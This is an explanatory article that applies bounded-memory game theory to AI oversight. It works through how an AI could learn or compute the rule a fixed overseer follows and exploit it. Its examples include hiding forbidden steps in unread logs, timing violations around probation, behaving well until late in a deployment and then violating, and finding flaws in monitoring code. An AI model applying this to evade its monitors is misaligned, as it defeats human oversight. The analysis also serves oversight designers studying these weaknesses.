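# What bounded-memory game theory says about exploiting fixed oversight rules

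## What does it mean to model an oversight rule as a machine with limited memory?

Bounded-memory game theory studies players who can carry out only strategies of limited complexity. Such a player sorts all possible pasts into a limited number of cases and responds the same way to every past within a case, whereas the textbook player can respond differently to each one. Most of the theory concerns repeated games, in which the same players play the same simple game many times and can react to earlier rounds. One of its main questions is how much a player gains by having more memory than the opponent. An overseer who checks an AI system by a rule, and an AI that could benefit from working out the rule, are players in a game of this kind.

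The field goes back to a survey of repeated games that Robert Aumann published in 1981. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, credit Aumann with both of its standard models, finite automata and bounded recall, although Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, mentions earlier unpublished notes by Marschak and McGuire. The early work studied cooperation, usually in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, trace the first hint that limited memory could lead to cooperation to the summer of 1978, when Aumann and Mordecai Kurz worked out the game for players who remember only the opponent's last move. After they eliminated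 the inferior strategies, only "tit for tat" was left: start friendly, then copy the other player's last move. Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that even a very generous limit on complexity makes cooperation possible in a game of known length, where unlimited players would betray each other in every round. A year later, Rubinstein studied players who also prefer strategies that need less memory. Neyman's student Elchanan Ben-Porath turned to games of pure conflict, first in a master's thesis and then in a paper. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked the question closest to oversight, which is how complex a player's strategies must be before the player gains anything from the other's limits.

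### The two-log audit

A small example illustrates most of the concepts. In each round, an AI does a task that produces two logs, A and B, and hides one forbidden step in one of them. The overseer has time to read only one log. If the step is in that log, the overseer finds it and scores 1. Otherwise, the step goes through and the overseer scores 0. The AI loses whatever the overseer gains, which makes this a zero-sum game.

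Suppose the overseer tosses a fair coin to decide which log to read. The overseer then finds the step half of the time, wherever the AI puts it. The overseer cannot do better against a competent AI, because the AI can also toss a coin to decide where to put the step, and then the overseer finds it half of the time whichever log they read. One half is the value of this game, meaning the average payoff that a player who is free to randomise can guarantee. A biased coin does worse because the AI can exploit the bias. If the overseer reads log A seven times in ten, they will find only three steps in ten once the AI notices and puts every step in log B.

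Now take away the coin and let the AI foresee which log the overseer will open. The overseer finds nothing at all. The predicted payoff of a game is the most that a player can guarantee against an opponent who foresees every move, and in the audit it is 0. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, describe it as the value of the game when the opponent is "clairvoyant". In symbols, let h(i, j) be the overseer's payoff from reading log i when the step is in log j, and let p(i) be the probability of reading log i. Then

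value = maxₚ minⱼ Σᵢ p(i) h(i, j) = 1/2

predicted payoff = maxᵢ minⱼ h(i, j) = 0

The distance between the two numbers is what an AI stands to win by predicting its overseer.

The research literature mostly studies this game under the name matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If a found step scores +1 and a missed step scores −1, an overseer who finds a share f of the steps has an average payoff of 2f − 1. A payoff of 0 in those papers therefore means that the overseer finds half of the steps, and −1 means that the overseer finds none. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) gives the payoff table and the game's only equilibrium, in which both players choose heads and tails with equal probability. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither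 player gains by changing strategy alone. In Neyman and Spencer's version, the player with more memory wants the coins to match, whereas the AI wants a mismatch, but swapping the two logs' names for one player turns either version into the other.

In the repeated audit, both players learn after every round what the other did. The AI sees which log the overseer opened, and an overseer who finds nothing in log A can infer that the step was in log B. This inference works only because the AI hides a step in every round. The audit leaves out the AI's option of behaving well, which matters most when the overseer can announce a rule and commit to it. With that option, an overseer who finds nothing in the opened log can't tell whether the AI hid nothing or hid a step in the other log.

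A payoff in the repeated game is a long-run average, meaning the limit of the average payoff over the first T rounds as T grows. This convention simplifies the mathematics, but it gives no weight to any finite number of early rounds. If an AI loses to the overseer in nine of every ten rounds for a million rounds and then never loses again, the overseer's long-run average is zero. Anyone running a real audit would care about those 900,000 catches, so a theorem about long-run averages needs to be paired with a result on how long the AI takes to stop getting caught.

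### A rule with two states

An overseer that doesn't randomize has about 2.1 billion possible strategies in an audit of just five rounds. A strategy needs an instruction for the first round, for each of the two things the AI may have done in it, for each of the four things it may have done over the first two rounds, and so on. That makes 31 situations with two choices in each, or 2³¹ strategies. Neyman (1997), in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, remarks that writing down the number of strategies for a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Most of these strategies are lists of arbitrary reactions that no person or program could store.

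The automaton is a way of cutting the set down. Formally, an automaton for the overseer has four parts:

- a finite set of states Q
- an initial state q₁ in Q
- an action function f, which assigns to each state the log that the overseer reads in it
- a transition function g, which takes the present state and the place where the AI has just hidden its step, and gives the next state

The number of states is the automaton's size. Between one round and the next the machine carries nothing forward except its state.

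Ben-Porath illustrates the definition with a two-state machine. In the audit, the equivalent overseer reads log A until the AI first hides a step in log B, then reads log B in every later round.

| State | Log the overseer reads | Next state if the step was in A | Next state if the step was in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | A | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same machine is called grim trigger. It cooperates until the other player betrays, then betrays forever. Tit for tat also needs two states. Rubinstein's examples include a rule that punishes a betrayal for exactly three rounds. It needs four states, one for ordinary play and one for each round of punishment, because it has to keep track of how many rounds are left.

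When two automata play each other, the game must eventually repeat itself. If the overseer's machine has n states and the AI's has m, there are n × m possible pairs of states. Once a pair recurs, the same sequence of play follows it again. With 10 states on one side and 50 on the other, play settles into a cycle of at most 500 rounds, and the long-run average payoff is the average over that cycle.

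### Why count states?

After any past that could have occurred under a strategy, what the strategy prescribes from then on is itself a strategy, called a continuation. *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Stanford, 1988) defined a strategy's complexity as the number of different continuations it has, and observed that this number equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that carries out the strategy. This minimum is therefore a property of the strategy itself and is the same however somebody draws the machine.

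An automaton's current state determines how it will respond to all later moves, so a machine with s states can have at most s different continuations. Conversely, we can build a machine with one state for each continuation. In each state, the machine makes that continuation's first move and then switches, based on the other player's move, to the state for the continuation that now applies. *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (Chen, 2010) compares the result to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which computer scientists use to find the smallest machine that can recognise a given set of strings.

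The two-state rule has two continuations, the rule itself and "read log B for ever". An overseer who reads the logs in the repeating order A, A, B has three, one for each place in the cycle. If an overseer instead reads log B in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and log A in all the others, the gaps keep widening, so no two continuations are the same and no finite automaton can carry out the rule, even though it is easy to state. An automaton's size measures how much a player has to keep track of during play, which has little to do with how long the rule takes to explain.

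The memory a rule needs is also separate from how hard the rule was to find. Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting it, and suggests picturing players of unlimited ability who must leave the play to limited devices. That picture fits an AI whose training has already searched for a strategy, but it overestimates an overseer who has to think up a rule in an afternoon.

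### From states to bits

A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible states, so s states correspond to log₂(s) bits. This conversion matters because the theorems are stated in numbers of states, and a large number of states can take little memory. A thousand states fit into 10 bits, and a kilobyte has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible states.

Neyman and Spencer show that in matching pennies, a player needs roughly 2ⁿ states to predict nearly every move of an opponent who has picked an n-state machine at random. If an overseer's machine has 1,000 states, the AI needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with 302 digits. That many states take only 1,000 bits of memory, or 125 bytes, about as much as a short text message. But the growth is still exponential when the overseer's memory is also measured in bits. An overseer's machine that makes full use of 64 bits has 2⁶⁴ states, so the AI needs about 2⁶⁴ bits, which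 is more than two billion gigabytes.

The logarithm of the number of states measures only working memory, the part that changes during play. It leaves out the table that specifies what to do in each state. An overseer with an arbitrary reading list of a million entries needs only 20 bits to keep its place, but the list must also be stored somewhere. Rubinstein calls counting states a "naive" measure and notes that others might take the complexity of the transition function into account. The omission is serious for an AI with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, because nobody could write out its table. The AI would need a compact program that computes the entries as they come up, and the number of states alone doesn't determine whether such a program exists.

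### Automata and bounded recall

The other standard way to limit memory is to limit how far back it reaches. A player with bounded recall sees only the last t rounds and must act the same way whenever those rounds are the same. An overseer who deletes all records after thirty days has bounded recall. An overseer modeled as an automaton instead has something like a small notebook, and can keep an entry forever but must choose what to write down. Ben-Porath regards this freedom to choose what to keep as the main difference between the two models.

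An automaton with 4ᵗ states can do whatever a player with recall t can do. Each round of the audit has four possible outcomes, since there are two logs to read and two places to hide the step. So t rounds have at most 4ᵗ possible histories, and the automaton can use one state for each. For ten rounds, that is about a million states, or 20 bits.

The conversion fails in the opposite direction, as the two-state rule from the table shows. Suppose the AI hid a step in log B in the opening round and has used log A ever since. The overseer is reading log B. If the AI had used log A from the start, the overseer would be reading log A. After t more rounds, the AI's last t moves are the same in both cases, however large t is. So no overseer who looks only at the AI's last t moves can follow the rule, even though it needs only one bit of memory.

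Aumann and Sorin define recall by the opponent's moves alone, and point out how much this choice matters. Players who can also see their own recent moves can use them to store information. An overseer who sees that the last log opened was B knows that the switch has happened, so recall of a single round is enough. But for a slightly longer rule, no fixed length of recall is enough, even if players see their own moves. Suppose the overseer reads log A, ignores the first step in log B, and switches to log B for good after the second. This rule takes three states, for no steps in log B, one step, and two. The overseer reads log A in both of the first two states, so after a long quiet stretch, both players' recent moves are the same whether or not there was an early step in log B. Yet the next step in log B should make the overseer switch only if there was an earlier one. Ben-Porath gives a similar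 example from the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player punishes a betrayal in the opening round forever but forgives later ones.

### What "fixed" and "adaptive" can mean

People who call an oversight rule fixed often mean a set schedule, such as checking log A on weekdays and log B at weekends. An overseer following a schedule ignores what the AI does. Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2016), in *The complexity of interacting automata*, call machines that ignore the other player "oblivious", and note that an oblivious automaton can only produce a sequence that repeats after at most as many rounds as the automaton has states.

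The two-strike rule fixes in advance what the overseer will do after every possible history, so anyone who knows the rule and the history so far can predict the next reading. The rule is still not a schedule, because the overseer's readings depend on what the AI does, and in everyday speech it might be called adaptive for that reason.

Chance can enter a rule in two ways. In a random draw, the overseer chooses one deterministic rule by lottery before play begins and then keeps to it. With fresh randomness, the overseer tosses a new private coin in every round. Ben-Porath's theorems, like Neyman and Spencer's, concern the random draw. Neyman also describes automata whose states prescribe a lottery over actions, and such an automaton needs only one state to toss a fair coin in every round. No random draw over deterministic machines can reproduce that behaviour, however large the machines, because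 the chosen machine's readings must eventually repeat against an AI that keeps using the same log. With one state and an endless supply of private coin tosses, the overseer is sure to find half of the steps in the long run. Neyman therefore calls the theory of two-player zero-sum repeated games trivial when the automata can use these lotteries. The hard questions arise when the overseer has no such supply of coin tosses or must settle on a rule before the first round.

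A set schedule, a rule that reacts and a rule that uses chance are all fixed in the sense that matters for the theorems, because the overseer never revises them. A learning rule changes the checks according to how past checks turned out. Suppose the overseer keeps a running tally, adding one whenever the step was in log A and subtracting one whenever it was in log B, and reads log A if the tally is zero or above and log B otherwise. That is a crude learning algorithm. If the tally stops at 100 in either direction, it has 201 possible values, so the procedure is an automaton with 201 states, which fit into 8 bits. Its transition table is complete before the first round and never changes. Any deterministic learning algorithm that runs in finite memory is likewise a larger fixed automaton, and the theorems about automata of that size apply to it. Bavly and Peretz note that the bounds in these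 theorems need not be small, and that a strategy within them need not be simple in any ordinary sense.

The model excludes an overseer who, after an incident, replaces the rule on grounds that nobody had specified beforehand. Either player can still learn in a narrower sense. Ben-Porath's proof that a large enough machine can beat any smaller one relies on an automaton that first identifies the opposing machine from its moves, then switches to the part of itself built to exploit that machine.

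## How much memory does an AI need to exploit one fixed rule?

An AI that knows the overseer's rule doesn't have to identify it. Suppose the rule is an automaton with n states, and the AI knows its full table and starting state. The AI can then work out the overseer's state in every round, as long as it sees everything the automaton reacts to. This leaves a one-player planning problem called a Markov decision process. The AI picks a move in each state, and the probabilities of each payoff and next state depend only on the current state and that move. Dynamic programming solves the problem by calculating how good each state is for the AI and then finding the best move in each one.

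Let r(s, a) be the AI's expected payoff from move a when the overseer is in state s, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the next state is s′. The unknowns are g, the AI's best long-run average payoff, and a number v(s) for each state, which measures how good a position the state is for the AI. For every state s,

g + v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The move that attains the maximum is the AI's best move in s. The equation takes this simple form if no move can lock the AI out of part of the machine for good. Otherwise g depends on the state as well.

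If the overseer's machine has n states, the AI can run a copy of it with its own best move written into each state, so n states are enough for a best response. Makarov (2020) notes in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* that some rules require all n. One such rule is a reading list of n entries with no shorter repeating pattern. If the AI's moves alone determine the overseer's next state, one best response is a cycle of moves repeated forever. Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995) point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* that dynamic programming finds this cycle efficiently. Because 10 bits can distinguish 1,000 states, an AI that knows a 1,000-state rule needs 10 bits of working memory to exploit it, compared with roughly 1,000 bits if the overseer has picked such a machine at random.

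### A probation rule

Suppose an overseer inspects each round with probability 0.1. After catching a violation, the overseer inspects each of the next five rounds, then returns to normal. Another catch during those five rounds restarts the count. The AI gains 1 for each undetected violation, loses L for each catch, and gets 0 for each round without a violation. Each inspection in the normal phase is decided independently at random, but the AI notices every catch, so it always knows which of six states the overseer is in (normal, or one of the five rounds of certain inspection).

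| State | Chance of inspection | AI's best move if L is below 9 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 | violate | probation 1 after a catch, otherwise normal |
| Probation 1 to 4 | 1 | behave | the next probation state |
| Probation 5 | 1 | behave | normal |

During probation, the AI would lose L for a violation and prolong the inspections, so it complies. In the normal phase, it is first caught in the tenth round on average, after nine unnoticed violations. It then complies for five rounds of probation. It therefore earns 9 − L over an average of 15 rounds, or (9 − L)/15 per round. The equation gives the same answer. With v(normal) = 0, the first probation state has v = −5g, because the AI forgoes the average earnings g in each of the five rounds. The normal state then gives g = 0.9 − 0.1(L + 5g).

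With L = 2, the AI earns 7/15, or about 0.47, per round. If L is above 9, the figure is negative and the AI does better by always behaving.

Without probation, the AI would earn (9 − L)/10 per round, so the five rounds of full inspection cut its earnings by a third but leave the break-even point at L = 9. With inspection probability p and k rounds of probation, the AI earns (1 − p − pL)/(1 + pk) per round. Because k appears only in the denominator, lengthening the probation never makes a profitable violation unprofitable. This changes if the AI also loses privileges worth c per round of probation, which has the same effect on its earnings as raising L by kc.

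The rule also wastes inspections. Against an AI that exploits it, the overseer inspects on average once in the ten normal rounds and five times during probation, or 6 rounds in 15 (40 percent). If the overseer instead inspected every round with probability 0.4, violating would earn the AI an average of 0.6 − 0.4L per round. With L = 2, that is −0.2, so the AI would stop violating.

### Does a longer memory help?

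The AI in this example needs six states, which fit into three bits. Keeping a record of the last thousand rounds would not let it find a better strategy. This follows from a general result about memory that Press and Dyson (2012) prove in an appendix to *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, a paper best known for strategies that extort an unfair share from the other player.

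Suppose the overseer's move x depends only on the recent history H₀, while the AI's move y depends on H₀ and also on an older history H₁ that the overseer has forgotten. Once H₀ is given, the overseer's move has nothing to do with H₁. Hence

P(x, y | H₀) = P(x | H₀) × Σ P(y | H₀, H₁) P(H₁ | H₀)

where the sum runs over all older histories. The sum is just the probability that the AI makes move y after H₀, averaged over everything that may have happened earlier. An AI that remembers only H₀ can toss a coin with that bias. Every pair of moves then occurs as often as before, and long-run payoffs depend on nothing else.

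For example, suppose that in the two-log audit the overseer reads the log where the last step was with probability 0.8. An AI chooses logs using a formula over the past thousand rounds, and the formula leaves the step in the same log 30 percent of the time. The overseer finds 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38 percent of the steps. The overseer would find the same percentage if the AI ignored the earlier rounds and kept the step in the same log at random with probability 0.3. The AI does best by switching logs every time, which lowers the percentage to 20 and requires remembering only the last round.

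The theorem holds when the players repeat the same game indefinitely, payoffs are averages over the whole of play, and the overseer's rule stays fixed. It shows only that an equally good short-memory strategy exists. Press and Dyson note that to compute it, the player with the longer memory has to play or simulate the game long enough to find the averages.

*K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) shows that in an infinitely repeated game, a rule that depends on the last k rounds always has a best response that also depends on only the last k rounds, and that some rules require a memory that long. But if the game has a known end after T rounds, some rules that depend on only the last round have no best response with constant memory. Against tit for tat, for example, a player should cooperate until the last round and then betray, but a player who remembers only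 recent moves can't tell when the last round has come. The player also needs to count rounds, which takes little memory.

*Should I Remember More Than You?*, a later paper by Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, replaces "the last k rounds" with any summary of the past. By its theorem, as LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, if one player's strategy depends on the past only through such a summary, the other has a best response based on the same summary, even if later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. The summary must be one that can be updated from its old value and the latest round. An overseer who reacts to the number of alarms in the past thirty days doesn't meet this condition, because updating the number requires knowing whether an alarm has just dropped out of the window. The AI has to keep track of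 the alarms' dates, as does any automaton that carries out the rule. LaPorte and colleagues add that, for summaries of a bounded number of rounds, any strategy has a counterpart based on the same summary that gives both players the same payoffs.

In some games, the AI can respond optimally with less memory than the overseer has. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, prove this for overseers who react to the AI's last n moves, when each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own move and another that depends on the other player's move. The AI then has a best response that depends only on its own last n − 1 moves. Inspection games don't have this payoff structure, because an inspection hurts the AI only if there is a violation to find.

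These results also mean that a designer who wants to know how badly an AI could exploit a short-memory rule needs to check only short-memory opponents, because an opponent with a longer memory can do no better. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) characterises short-memory rules against which full cooperation is the other player's best response, however much that player remembers.

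A longer memory helps when the AI faces several overseers with different rules. In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) found that strategies with a memory of one round do worse against several opponents, and that optimised strategies with longer memory can outperform them.

### How hard is the best response to compute?

Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that the time needed to find a best response grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if the number of players is fixed, but that the problem is hard if the number of players can vary. When several overseers each use their own machine, the AI faces the equivalent of one large machine with a state for every combination of the overseers' states. Three overseers with 10 states each have 1,000 combinations,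 and twenty have 10²⁰.

The same kind of growth occurs when the AI knows only that the overseer has drawn one of several automata by lottery, because the AI has to track the state each remaining candidate would be in. Ben-Porath (1990) proved in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* that finding a best response to such a lottery takes more than polynomial time in general, and so does checking whether a given automaton is a best response. Both problems become polynomial if the number of automata in the lottery is known in advance.

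"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, so the computation is practical for the AI only if the overseer's machine has few enough states to list. If the overseer's program makes full use of 64 bits of memory, dynamic programming has to visit all 2⁶⁴ states. Chen and Tang therefore limit the overseer's computing time instead of the number of states, and show that computing the best response to a strategy can be much harder than computing the strategy itself. Nachbar and Zame describe a similar gap for automata in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*. Every automaton has a best response that some automaton can carry out, but there may be no automaton that can find it, although a general-purpose computer always can.

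The AI's problem is harder when the overseer changes state by a private lottery, because the AI no longer knows which state it is playing against. Freund and colleagues prove that just approximating the AI's best payoff is then PSPACE-complete, even if the AI has the full table. Computer scientists believe such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

An AI may have no best response to a fixed oversight rule. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, by Fortnow and Whang, gives an example using matching pennies. The AI loses every round in which it keeps showing tails, but the overseer tosses a private coin each round and eventually enters a state where heads wins every round from then on. If the AI switches to heads before that happens, it wins only half of the remaining rounds. After k rounds of waiting, the chance of switching too early is 2⁻ᵏ, so waiting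 one more round always helps. But waiting forever is the worst choice, because the AI then loses every round. This result depends on scoring the AI by its long-run average, which ignores the losses from any finite wait. An AI that prefers earlier gains would settle on some number of rounds to wait.

### Learning an unknown rule

An AI that joins an audit already under way may know the rule without knowing the overseer's current state. Makarov gives a proof, which he calls folklore, that if the overseer's machine has n states, n² states are enough for the AI to handle this. The AI's machine contains up to n copies of the overseer's machine. In the first copy, the AI acts as if the overseer had started in state 1. If the AI is caught, that guess was wrong, and it moves to a second copy, entering at a point fixed in advance to match the state the overseer would now be in if it had started in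 state 2, and so on. After at most n − 1 catches, the overseer never catches the AI again. Makarov suspects that the AI needs fewer than n² states, since calculations for up to four states suggest that n may be enough.

An AI with more memory gets caught far fewer times. It can track every possible starting state and always hide the step in whichever log most of those states would leave closed. Each catch then rules out at least half of the remaining starting states. For a rule with 1,000 states, the AI gets caught at most 9 times instead of 999.

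The same majority vote works when the AI knows only how many states the rule has. Makarov counts n²ⁿ⁺¹ × 2ⁿ possible tables for a machine with n states and two actions. The AI is therefore caught at most (2n + 1) log₂ n + n times, which is 79 times for a rule with 10 states and about 20,900 times for one with 1,000. This bound grows in proportion to n log n. If the game has many more rounds than the bound, the AI is caught in a negligible share of them.

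Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Two-person repeated games with finite automata*, studied an n-state player against an opponent with unlimited memory. As Neyman and Spencer state the result for zero-sum games, the n-state player's average falls to the predicted payoff if the number of rounds T grows faster than n log n. In the audit, the opponent doesn't need unlimited memory because 2ᵀ states are enough to record which log the overseer opened, using one bit per round. For a 1,000-state rule and two million rounds, the record takes 250 kilobytes, and the majority vote keeps the overseer's catches to about 1 percent.

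In 1997 Neyman conjectured that an overseer who picks a machine at random can still secure the full value of the game if T grows more slowly than n log n. Nobody had proved this by 2008. The conjecture is plausible because each entry in the transition table names one of n states and so can hold log₂ n random bits, or about n log n bits for the whole table. The overseer can certainly secure that value for n rounds by using each state once to store a random reading.

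The majority vote is impractical because a 1,000-state rule is one of about 10⁶³⁰⁰ possible tables, and the AI would have to compute every table's prediction in every round. Feasible methods build a model of the machine from its reactions. The classic one is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. The learner keeps a list of histories and a list of test sequences, and treats two histories as the same state as long as the machine reacts to every test the same way after both. When a prediction fails, the learner gets a new test that splits one state into two. This can happen at most n − 1 times for a machine with n states.

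L* has to restart the machine each time it runs a test after a different past, and an AI can't restart its overseer. In 1993, Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire removed the need for restarts by using homing sequences. A homing sequence is a fixed series of moves after which the learner can tell from the machine's responses which state the machine is in, wherever it started. For example, if an overseer reads the logs in the repeating order A, A, B, the AI can work out where the overseer is in the cycle by watching any two consecutive rounds. After seeing A, A, it knows that B comes next, and the pairs A, B and B, A also each occur at only one point in the cycle.

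Fortnow and Whang turn this idea into a complete strategy for matching pennies. The AI plays a candidate homing sequence and notes the response. For each response, it keeps a list of moves that have won afterwards, plays that list, and then tries one more move. It adds the new move to the list if that move wins, and the opposite move if it loses. If a move already on the list loses, two states have given the same response, so the AI lengthens the homing sequence to tell them apart. For a rule with n states, this can happen at most n(n − 1)/2 times, and each extension adds at most n² + 3n moves. A 10-state rule therefore requires at most 45 extensions of up to 130 moves each. Once a list is long enough, the AI finds the cycle in it and repeats that cycle forever. The AI doesn't need to know n, because it can start by assuming two states and double the number whenever the assumption fails.

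Both the computing time and the number of rounds grow only polynomially with n. The AI is caught more times than under the majority vote, because it plays the homing sequence to gather information, without trying to win.

### Steering the overseer

Fortnow and Whang's strategy works because, in matching pennies, some move gets past the overseer whatever state they are in, so the AI only has to predict the overseer's next move. In the probation example, no violation benefits the AI in some states, and the AI has to lead the overseer out of them. Freund and colleagues study this problem in a game they call contract, where the AI earns 1 only if it acts in a round when the other side also chooses to sign. For an overseer, signing corresponds to leaving a gap in the checks.

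One example from Freund and colleagues is an opponent who rewards restraint. Suppose the overseer leaves a gap in the first round, and afterwards only if the AI passed up a gap one or two rounds earlier. An AI that uses two gaps in a row will never see another. If it alternates between passing up a gap and using one, it gets away with a violation in half of all rounds, and no strategy does better. For overseers of this general type, Freund and colleagues give an efficient method that earns at least half of what the best strategy would, even though the AI has to discover the relevant delays during play.

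Another of their opponents tolerates the AI's successes as long as they make up less than a certain share of all rounds, much like an overseer who investigates only when the incident rate passes 2 percent. The AI can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it. After N rounds, every observed share is a fraction with a denominator of at most N, so two different shares are at least 1/N² apart, and the AI makes fewer than 2 log₂ N wrong predictions, or fewer than 40 in a million rounds. This rule is one of the easiest to learn, even though no finite automaton can carry it out exactly, because it depends on counts that can grow without limit.

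At the opposite extreme, some rules have few states but take impractically long to learn. Fortnow and Whang construct an n-state machine that does not cooperate until the other player has made a particular sequence of n − 1 moves. Freund and colleagues call such machines combination locks. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sequences, and for every learning strategy there is at least one that it fails to play in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. With 41 states, that is about 1.1 trillion rounds, or 35,000 years at one round per second. An AI that has read the machine's table can play the right sequence in 40 rounds, using six bits of memory.

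Overseers don't usually install codes that switch off their own checks, but a monitoring system may have a forgotten maintenance mode or may fail after an unlikely series of events. Trial and error is a poor way to find such a flaw, but dynamic programming on the system's source code finds it at once. Keeping the rule secret therefore helps the overseer a lot if the flaw lies behind a long, arbitrary sequence, but hardly at all if the rule is a simple reading schedule.

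Randomness can make the audit as hard to learn as the game of contract. If the overseer tosses a fair coin to decide whether to read in every ordinary state, and reads predictably only in a remote one, the AI has nothing to gain until it finds the code that leads there. But Freund and colleagues give an efficient method for learning to play any game against machines that act by tossing a biased coin in each state, provided the machine has a low cover time. The cover time is the number of random moves after which a player has more likely than not visited every state.

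A short cover time is sufficient for fast learning but not necessary, as the probation rule shows. Formally, that rule is a combination lock whose code is five rounds of good behaviour. An AI that violated at random in half of the rounds would need 62 rounds on average to get out of probation, and more than two billion if probation lasted thirty rounds. But a combination lock keeps out learners only if its code is arbitrary, and this code is not, so any AI that thinks of behaving well gets out in the minimum time.

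### Overseers who never forgive

Some rules don't let the AI recover from a mistake, unlike those considered so far. Suppose an AI has one of two overseers, and doesn't know which. Both start by granting it access to some resource. The first never reacts to misuse, while the second withdraws access permanently after a single misuse. Each round, the AI gets 3 for using the resource properly, 4 for misusing it and 1 if it has no access, as in Fortnow and Whang's version of the prisoner's dilemma. Its best response is to misuse the resource every round under the first overseer and never under the second, but it can only tell them apart by misusing the resource. Doing so lets it gain 1 per round if the overseer is tolerant, but lowers its payoff by 2 per round from then on if the overseer is strict. Misuse is therefore worth trying only if the AI puts the chance of the tolerant overseer above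 two thirds.

For this reason, no learning strategy can be best against every automaton. Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet avoided the problem in 1989 by considering only automata in which a path leads from any state to any other, so that the other player can undo every mistake. Fortnow and Whang allow what they call vengeful strategies but lower the standard. The learner gets a "grace period" and then has to do as well as any strategy that made the same opening moves. An AI that loses its access in the first round and then does as well as it can without it meets this standard. The theorem that a learner can eventually do its best against any automaton is therefore much weaker than it sounds when being caught once has permanent consequences.

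### What does it cost to get caught while learning?

Long-run averages don't show how much an AI loses while learning the rule, but the bounds on the number of catches can be used to estimate it. Against a 10-state rule in the two-log audit, an AI that uses the majority vote is caught at most 79 times. If it loses 9 points for each catch and gains 1 for each unnoticed step, it is ahead after 790 rounds at the latest. If the overseer shuts the AI down after the third catch, this guarantee is useless, because the AI may still be far from knowing the rule.

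Suppose the overseer in the probation example still inspects with probability 0.1 but withdraws the AI permanently at the first catch. Let L = 2, and let V be the AI's expected total earnings from later rounds. A violation brings 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average in the current round, but the AI also loses V with probability 0.1, an average loss of 0.1V. So the AI gains on average by violating only if V is below 7.

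If the AI earns nothing except from violations, V never reaches 7, so the AI violates from the start. It earns about 7 in total before the overseer catches it, as much as it would earn every 15 rounds under the probation rule. If the AI also earns 0.01 for every round in which it operates, V is above 7 as long as more than 40 rounds remain after the present one. In a deployment of 10,000 rounds, the AI then behaves for the first 9,959 rounds and violates in the last 41 until it is caught. For most of the rounds in which it behaves, its future earnings from operating are enough to deter it from violating. In the last 700 or so of those rounds, these earnings total less than 7, and the AI keeps behaving because it also expects to gain from the final violations. The overseer's rule has only two states, but the AI needs to count the rounds to exploit it, as in the finite games that Chen and colleagues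 analysed.

Permanent withdrawal also has a drawback for the overseer. If one inspection in a thousand raises a false alarm, the overseer will withdraw an honest AI after 10,000 rounds on average.

An AI can still learn by watching, even if being caught once would end the game. If the overseer follows a schedule with n states, its actions in the first 2n − 1 rounds determine all its later ones, because any two different schedules of that size must differ somewhere in those rounds. For 1,000 states, the AI has to behave well for 1,999 rounds. Watching also shows how a reactive overseer treats an AI that behaves. To see how the overseer reacts to a violation, the AI has to commit one, unless it has already done so in training, where being caught does not end the game.

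## How much more memory is needed when the overseer picks its rule at random?

An AI that has read the overseer's table needs no more states than the overseer has. Suppose instead that the overseer picks an n-state rule at random and keeps it secret. The AI knows the probability of each rule, but must choose its own m-state machine before the first round. Let V(n, m) be the long-run average payoff that the overseer can guarantee in this game. V(n, m) is never below the predicted payoff, because the overseer can use a one-state machine that repeats the action that does best against an opponent who predicts it.

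Whether picking its rule at random gains the overseer anything more depends on m. Ben-Porath proved that if m is large enough, V(n, m) equals the predicted payoff, so in the two-log audit the overseer ends up finding nothing. Ben-Porath also proved that if ln(m)/n tends to 0 as n grows, V(n, m) tends to the value of the game, so the overseer finds half of the steps, as if it tossed a fresh coin in every round.

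### Guess and refute

To prove the first theorem, Ben-Porath builds a single AI machine that beats every n-state rule, so picking a rule at random doesn't help the overseer. The AI acts as if the overseer had drawn one particular rule, and switches to another guess as soon as the overseer does something that rule wouldn't do.

Suppose the overseer has drawn one of four schedules: always A, always B, alternating from A, or alternating from B. This four-state machine eventually beats all of them:

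| State | AI hides the step in | Next state if the step goes through | Next state if the overseer finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | B | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 2 | never happens |
| 4 | A | 4 | never happens |

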